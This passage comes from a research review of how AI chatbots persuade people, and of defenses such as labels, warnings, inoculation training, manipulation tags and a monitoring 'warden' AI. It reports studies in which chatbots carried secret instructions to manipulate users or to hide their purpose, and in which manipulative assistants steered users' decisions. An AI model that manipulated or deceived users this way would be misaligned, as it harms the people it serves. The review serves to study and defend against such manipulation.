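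*Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, October 2025) found that people underestimated how much the gap between their position and an AI's shrank during a debate. The study recruited 266 Americans and had most of them debate a controversial question for at least ten minutes with GPT-4o, which began on the opposite side. With the standard version of the chatbot, the measured gap shrank by 1.8 points on a five-point scale, or about 44 percent of the scale's full length. The gap that people perceived shrank by 2.3 points on a nine-point scale, or about 29 percent of its length.

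This is weak evidence about whether people notice changes in their own minds, because most of the change was in the AI's position. Participants' opinions changed barely more than those of a control group that read a fixed statement, while the model drifted toward whatever the participants had argued. People mainly failed to notice how far the AI had shifted. That is a separate risk, because a user who doesn't notice the shift may take the AI's eventual agreement as independent support. The final survey did ask people how much their own opinion had changed, but Jiang and colleagues do not compare those answers with the changes in participants' ratings in their main results.

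### Changed opinions and changed conduct

To study the second gap, researchers have to measure what people do as well as what they say. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, April 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Each participant talked with a model for about seven minutes, either about a real petition on a cause such as nuclear disarmament or animal welfare, or about something unrelated to politics. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive updates.

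The persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. They also raised support for the petitions. But the versions of the conversation that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The first experiment had 15 versions, made by combining five models with three kinds of conversation, and the second had eight persuasion strategies. Participants also rated how much new information they had learned. The table gives the correlations across these versions, where 1 means that two quantities rise together perfectly and 0 means that they have no linear relationship:

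| Correlation between | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on support and effect on signing | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Reported learning and effect on support | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Reported learning and effect on signing | −0.15 | −0.16 |

Instructions to provide information about the issue showed the largest gap between effects on stated opinions and effects on actions. In the first experiment, they raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other instructions, but they raised signing by 12 percentage points, compared with 13, so the larger change in stated opinions came with no detectable increase in signing. In the second, information was the weakest of the eight strategies for getting signatures, at 16.2 points, and a combination of all the strategies was the strongest, at 23.7.

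Signing could also rise with little change in opinion. The strategy that changed opinions least raised support by only 0.02 standard deviations, but every strategy raised signing by at least 16 percentage points. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, whereas signing rose mostly among people who already had. A supporter who signed could truthfully say that the AI had not changed their mind. Someone who guards against persuasion by watching for changes in their own opinions would miss this kind of influence.

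The near-zero correlations are imprecise because there were so few versions to compare. For the first experiment, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. The strategies also differed much less in their effect on signing than in their effect on support, so there was less variation in signing to explain. Signing a petition takes a minute, so the results may not apply to demanding or risky actions.

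### Reported learning and personal insight

The figure of 0.87 suggests that people have some awareness of what an AI does to their opinions. The conversations from which people said they learned the most were the ones that changed opinions the most. If people were simply unaware of the effect, their reports of learning should be unrelated to how far their opinions moved. The finding agrees with the reasons people gave for changing their minds in the debunking studies. It also fits *Thinking About Thinking* (2026), a review of 108 studies, which found that people are rarely completely unaware of how they reach judgments, though their understanding can be inaccurate or incomplete.

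But learning and being persuaded are different things. A participant can report correctly that a conversation was full of new facts without noticing that their opinion has shifted. The correlation is also between averages, and averages can line up perfectly even if no individual has any insight. Take four invented people, two of whom talk to a model that uses facts and two to a model that tells stories:

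| Person | Model uses | Learning reported, 0–100 | Shift in support, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | facts | 80 | 4 |
| Ben | facts | 60 | 8 |
| Cleo | stories | 60 | 1 |
| Dan | stories | 40 | 5 |

On average, the people who heard facts report more learning (70 against 50) and shift further (6 points against 3), so learning and persuasion rise together across the two models. But with each model, the person who reports learning more moved less. Ben moved furthest of all but reports no more learning than Cleo, who hardly moved.

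The same caution applies to the influence ratings that Wu and colleagues collected, which also match the measured shifts only on average. It applies as well to the lack of a link between opinions and signatures, because Hackenburg and colleagues did not rule out that people whose opinions changed were more likely to sign than people whose opinions stayed the same.

### What a decisive test would ask

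Researchers have directly measured people's mistakes about how balanced an assistant was and which side an AI took, and have recorded how much influence people felt. They have also measured effects on opinions and on signatures separately. But they still mostly infer that individuals don't notice an AI changing their opinions, based on ratings of how convincing a chatbot was, answers about an assistant's effect on an argument, or averages over whole groups.

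A decisive test would compare each person's account with that person's own record. Participants would rate a belief some days before the experiment, so that they couldn't simply repeat a number from memory. Chance would decide whether they then talked with a model that argued for the claim, one that argued against it or one that discussed something else. Afterward, they would rate the belief again and answer four questions:

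- What rating did you give the first time?
- How far did the conversation move you, and in which direction?
- Which side did the AI argue for?
- Was it trying to change your mind?

The researchers could pay for an accurate answer to the first question, so that nobody gained by looking consistent. If people the models pushed in opposite directions also remembered different starting points, their memories would have shifted toward their new beliefs, as seems to have happened with the writing assistants. If people who said that the conversation had not moved them at all were right, their beliefs should have changed in about the same way whichever side the model argued. Repeating the questions a month later would show whether people forget a change they noticed at the time.

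The test should also ask participants to do something, such as sign a petition, and then ask those who signed whether they would have done so without the conversation. Nobody can check one person's answer, but researchers can use the control group to check the total. Suppose 40 percent of people sign after a persuasive chat and 20 percent after an unrelated one. If the chat put nobody off, about half of the signers signed because of it. If only a tenth of the signers say they wouldn't have signed without the chat, most of the people the AI persuaded to sign don't know that it did.

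## Which defenses work and what they cost

Researchers have tested defenses that don't depend on people noticing an AI's influence, such as labels, warnings, training and a second AI that watches the conversation. Most of these trials measure only how much less people change their minds. Someone who ignored every argument would score perfectly but learn nothing, so a good defense has to block misleading arguments more than sound ones.

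Suppose someone hears 100 arguments from AI systems, each strong enough to move their beliefs by one point. The table shows how far they end up from where they started, with a plus sign for movement toward the truth:

| Arguments heard | No defense | Every argument halved | Only misleading arguments halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 toward the truth, 30 away | +40 | +20 | +55 |
| 30 toward the truth, 70 away | −40 | −20 | −5 |

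Discounting every argument by half halves the net gain in the first row and the net loss in the second. A uniform discount therefore helps only where misleading arguments predominate, while a selective one helps in both rows.

### A warning that blocked accurate information

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, measured a downside of distrust. Each of their 2,144 American participants held a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. GPT-4.1, instructed to stay truthful, argued for the economists' view over three rounds of messages.

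Before the chat, a quarter of the participants saw no message. Another quarter read a general notice that AI systems may be biased despite their designers' efforts. The rest read that ChatGPT's training data favored the political party they opposed. Half of them also read about political donations or remarks by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

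Without a message, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale of 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points after the warning about training data and by 0.86 after the version with Altman, 28 percent less than with no message (95 percent confidence interval 16 to 40). The share of people who completely gave up their misconception dropped from 34.4 to 22.1 percent. The general notice had no detectable effect.

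Because the AI was correcting misconceptions, the people who resisted it stayed further from the expert view. Those who saw the stronger warning wrote and argued more rather than tuning out, which would be a good sign if the chatbot had been misleading them.

DiGiuseppe and Robison portrayed the same company as left-wing to Republicans and right-wing to Democrats, using only true statements and real photographs. A politician who wanted supporters to ignore accurate corrections could do the same.

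### AI labels and disclosed instructions

Labeling messages as AI-written, a popular proposal, seems to have little effect. Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed people messages about public policies and varied the label. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. Almost 95 percent of the people who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how far opinions moved, how accurate people thought the message was, or whether they meant to share it.

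Since August 2, 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI. The week before, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested whether an AI label makes a chatbot less persuasive (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026). GPT-5.6 Terra chatted with 1,500 British adults on behalf of a supposed campaign and used facts to argue for one of 60 policies. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and by 13.1 with a prominent one. At least 98 percent of each group, including the one without a label, already knew they were talking to an AI.

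A third group saw the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, which told it what side to argue for, how to do so, and to hide its aim. Their support rose by only 6.3 points. They also argued back more and judged the campaign more harshly.

This disclosure halved the effect of a one-sided campaign, but it didn't help people tell the campaign's good arguments from its bad ones. Disclosure may weaken persuasion less when the AI is right, since warning believers that a debunking chatbot would try to change their minds made no detectable difference. Costello and colleagues estimated a probability of at least 97 percent that half or more of the debunking effect remained after the warning. The two disclosures differed, though, because the British participants also learned that the chatbot had been instructed to hide its purpose, which may have offended them more than the attempt to persuade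 them.

### Warnings and training beforehand

Forewarning means telling people, before they hear an argument, that someone may be trying to persuade them. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand tested a warning of a few sentences in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. The warning explained that people can prompt language models "to persuade or manipulate" and that models may emphasize one side of an issue. Participants then discussed either housing policy with GPT-4.1 or one of 15 other political questions with Grok 4.5.

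The warning cut the change in people's views by 48 percent (95 percent confidence interval 37 to 60). The models mostly argued against people's initial opinions, so some of the change was probably regression to the mean, which no warning can prevent. The warning may therefore have blocked more than half of the real persuasion. Telling people which side the model would take, in addition to warning them, made no detectable difference.

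General trust in AI did not fall significantly, and Orchinik and Rand take this as a sign that the warning protected specifically against persuasion. But they tested only political questions with reasonable arguments on both sides, so they don't know whether the warning would also weaken an accurate correction.

DiGiuseppe and Robison's general notice had no such effect. It described bias as a flaw that designers try to remove, whereas Orchinik and Rand's warning described a possible motive. The British experiment found a similar contrast between telling people that the speaker was an AI and telling them its purpose. People seem to become more careful when they suspect that someone wants something from them, although the experiments also differed in topic and model.

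Inoculation goes beyond a warning by having people practice against weakened versions of misleading arguments. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) proposes this training for people who use AI and traces the idea to psychologist William McGuire, who compared it to vaccination in 1961. A 2010 review of many experiments found that the resistance extends to arguments the training did not cover. One campaign showed about 5.4 million YouTube users 90-second videos on tactics such as scapegoating and false choices.

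*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge et al., 2026) reports the closest trial with chatbots. About half of the 274 participants acted as a language model in training. They predicted words, imitated sample answers and chose the replies that would earn the highest reward, and some exercises covered manipulation. The others watched a video about the history of AI. Everyone then talked with a chatbot that asked for a charitable donation, tried to get money out of them for no particular cause, or recommended hotels.

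The training lowered the odds of going along with the chatbot by 42 percent, with a plausible range of 4 to 65 percent. If half of untrained people went along, the 42 percent estimate would mean that about 37 percent of trained people did.

Training lowered success rates for the charity as well as the swindler. Among people who paid, those with training gave the charity more on average ($71.81 against $62.54) and the swindler less ($43.18 against $60.82). The training may have made people more discerning, but it also affected who paid at all, so these averages compare different kinds of people.

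### Help during the conversation

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built a chat window that tags manipulative replies. Users can click to see which phrase is manipulative and what motive it might serve, which a warning given beforehand can't show them. The study's 488 American participants asked for advice on subjects such as managing money from a chatbot with secret instructions to push them toward something harmful. Beliefs moved 15.3 points toward the chatbot's goal in an ordinary chat window, but only 3.3 points in the window with tags.

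The tags were accurate because the software took them from the chatbot's own plan, which a real manipulator would not share. Two human readers who tried to identify manipulation from the text of 100 replies agreed only moderately with each other, and a language model's judgments hardly agreed with either reader's. Because every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot, the trial can't show how often false alarms would make people reject good advice.

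*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested a second AI, or "warden", that read a user's conversation with an AI assistant and privately advised the user when it suspected manipulation. The warden judged how the assistant behaved rather than checking its facts. Among 120 people making decisions such as whom to hire, manipulative assistants steered the user's choice successfully 65.4 percent of the time without the warden and 30.4 percent with it. With the warden, honest assistants' success rate also fell, by 8.6 percentage points. In the hiring task, the warden sometimes mistook a fair discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for manipulation.

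If both kinds of mistake do equal harm, this warden is worth having when more than about one assistant in five is manipulative, since 8.6 / (8.6 + 35.0) is about 0.2. That is much better than a uniform discount, which is worth having only when more than half of assistants are manipulative. But if only one assistant in a hundred were manipulative, the warden would spoil about 24 good decisions for every bad one it prevented. The 8.6 figure is a rough estimate because it comes from only about 240 conversations with honest assistants.

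### Limits on the model

Compared with making listeners suspicious, limiting the model can reduce persuasion toward false beliefs with less loss of persuasion toward true ones, because a capable model can often identify false claims that a listener would miss. In experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, instructing the model to use only accurate arguments cut the effect of promoting conspiracy theories from 11.9 points to 4.6, but cut the effect of debunking them only from 12.9 to 11.0.

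The user of someone else's chatbot can't impose this limit, however. A listener's own caution works against any chatbot, but it is less precise. Few trials have measured how a defense affects both kinds of persuasion:

| Defense | Effect on one-sided or misleading persuasion | Effect on accurate persuasion | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI label | None detected | Mixed results | Chatbot's operator, or a regulator |
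| Disclosed aim or instructions | Cut by about half | None detected, but imprecise | Chatbot's operator, or a regulator |
| Warning that models can be told to persuade | Cut by about half | Unknown | Anyone who reaches the user first |
| Warning of partisan bias | Unknown | Cut by 28% | Anyone who reaches the user first, including politicians |
| Second AI as adviser | Success down 35 percentage points | Success down 8.6 percentage points | User, or the platform |
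| Truth constraint | Cut by about 60% | Cut by about 15% | Developer, or whoever writes the instructions |

A regulator could require operators to disclose their instructions, but the operator would still write the disclosure. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want these disclosures to be binding and open to audit. Users have the most control when they choose which chatbot to ask.

### Chatbots that ask questions

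A chatbot that offers no arguments can't mislead people with bad ones. Meyer and colleagues instructed a chatbot to act as a "street epistemologist", someone who asks people how they came to a belief and how reliable that method is. It asked conspiracy believers for their reasons and then for their reservations. Their belief fell, but the drop did not differ significantly from that among people who reflected without a chatbot. Among people with the strongest general tendency to see conspiracies behind events, these exercises had no detectable effect.

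This kind of reflection weakened everyday beliefs about as much as it weakened belief in conspiracy theories. A chatbot can also use it to steer people without stating any facts, because asking only about their doubts pushes them toward doubt. Meyer and colleagues warn that malicious actors could use the method to weaken belief in true claims.

Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, designed a chatbot that questions people more neutrally. They studied 1,173 Americans who discussed a policy, such as police use of live facial recognition, in groups of three. Before the discussion, some spent seven minutes with the chatbot, which asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing or watched an unrelated video.

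| Preparation | Changed their rating before the discussion | Average change by the end, on a seven-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's questions | 30.1% | 0.73 |
| Written questions | 23.0% | 0.76 |
| Unrelated video | 17.4% | 0.79 |

The chatbot prompted more people to reconsider early, but by the end all three groups had changed by about the same amount and in the same direction. Li and colleagues conclude that the chatbot did not systematically steer people. But a slant in its questions would show most clearly just before the discussion, because hearing from two other people could have corrected its effect.

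The groups that had talked to the chatbot also had better discussions, as scored by another AI (d = 0.31 compared with the video). They gave fuller reasons than the groups that had reflected in writing. The benefit appeared only in groups whose members disagreed.

### What an individual can do now

Checking an argument's key claims is inherently selective, and it is the best-supported defense an individual can use. In the quiz experiments by Jones and colleagues, people learned to resist an always-wrong model only if they saw the correct answers.

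Few people check a chatbot's claims unprompted. Even when tags exposed the chatbot's manipulation, participants in the study by Smith and colleagues asked it for sources or proof in only 21 of 1,927 messages. A chatbot that is misleading someone is also the wrong source for a check, so the check should use one that the chatbot's operator doesn't control. If an argument is accurate but one-sided, checking its claims won't reveal what it leaves out.

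Hearing the other side has moderate support as a defense. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technical subject. After reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, people were right 57.6 percent of the time, up from 41.3 percent before. People who talked to a single AI adviser, which argued for the true statement in some conversations and the false one in others, did not improve (51.3 percent before, 48.8 after).

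Guessing would have been right half the time, so people did only a little better than chance after the debates. People who start out wrong may also gain less. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), which covers disputed claims about COVID-19, two opposing advisers improved accuracy by 15.2 percent among people with mainstream beliefs and 4.7 percent among skeptics. Both studies used two AI systems assigned to opposite sides, so the results may not apply to asking one chatbot to argue against itself.

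The evidence for waiting before deciding is weak and indirect. In the political experiments, half or more of the persuasive effect had usually faded within about a month, so a later decision would depend less on the conversation. But the effect of accurate lessons about elections faded at least as fast, so waiting alone would weaken accurate and misleading arguments alike. Waiting is more useful when people spend the time checking claims and hearing the other side. Because people misremember their earlier opinions, it also helps to write down a belief and how confident you are in it before the conversation.

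The case for requiring more confidence to act on an argument than to believe it rests on reasoning rather than experiments. Suppose an AI recommends an investment that will gain $1,000 if its argument is right and lose $4,000 if it is wrong. Investing makes money on average only if the argument has more than an 80 percent chance of being right, because at 80 percent the expected gain (0.8 × $1,000) equals the expected loss (0.2 × $4,000). Someone who is 70 percent confident after hearing the AI's argument can think it is probably right and still decline to invest.

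The rule also applies when a chatbot prompts an action, such as signing a petition, without changing the person's opinion. Suspicion may not be enough to stop people from acting. In Smith and colleagues' study, the tags lowered ratings of the chatbot's ethics (d = 0.85) more than they lowered people's intention to follow its advice (d = 0.52).

How much evidence people should require before acting on a chatbot's claim depends on which mistake would be worse. If a chatbot tells someone that their chest pain could be a heart attack, they should call an ambulance even if they think the chatbot is probably wrong.
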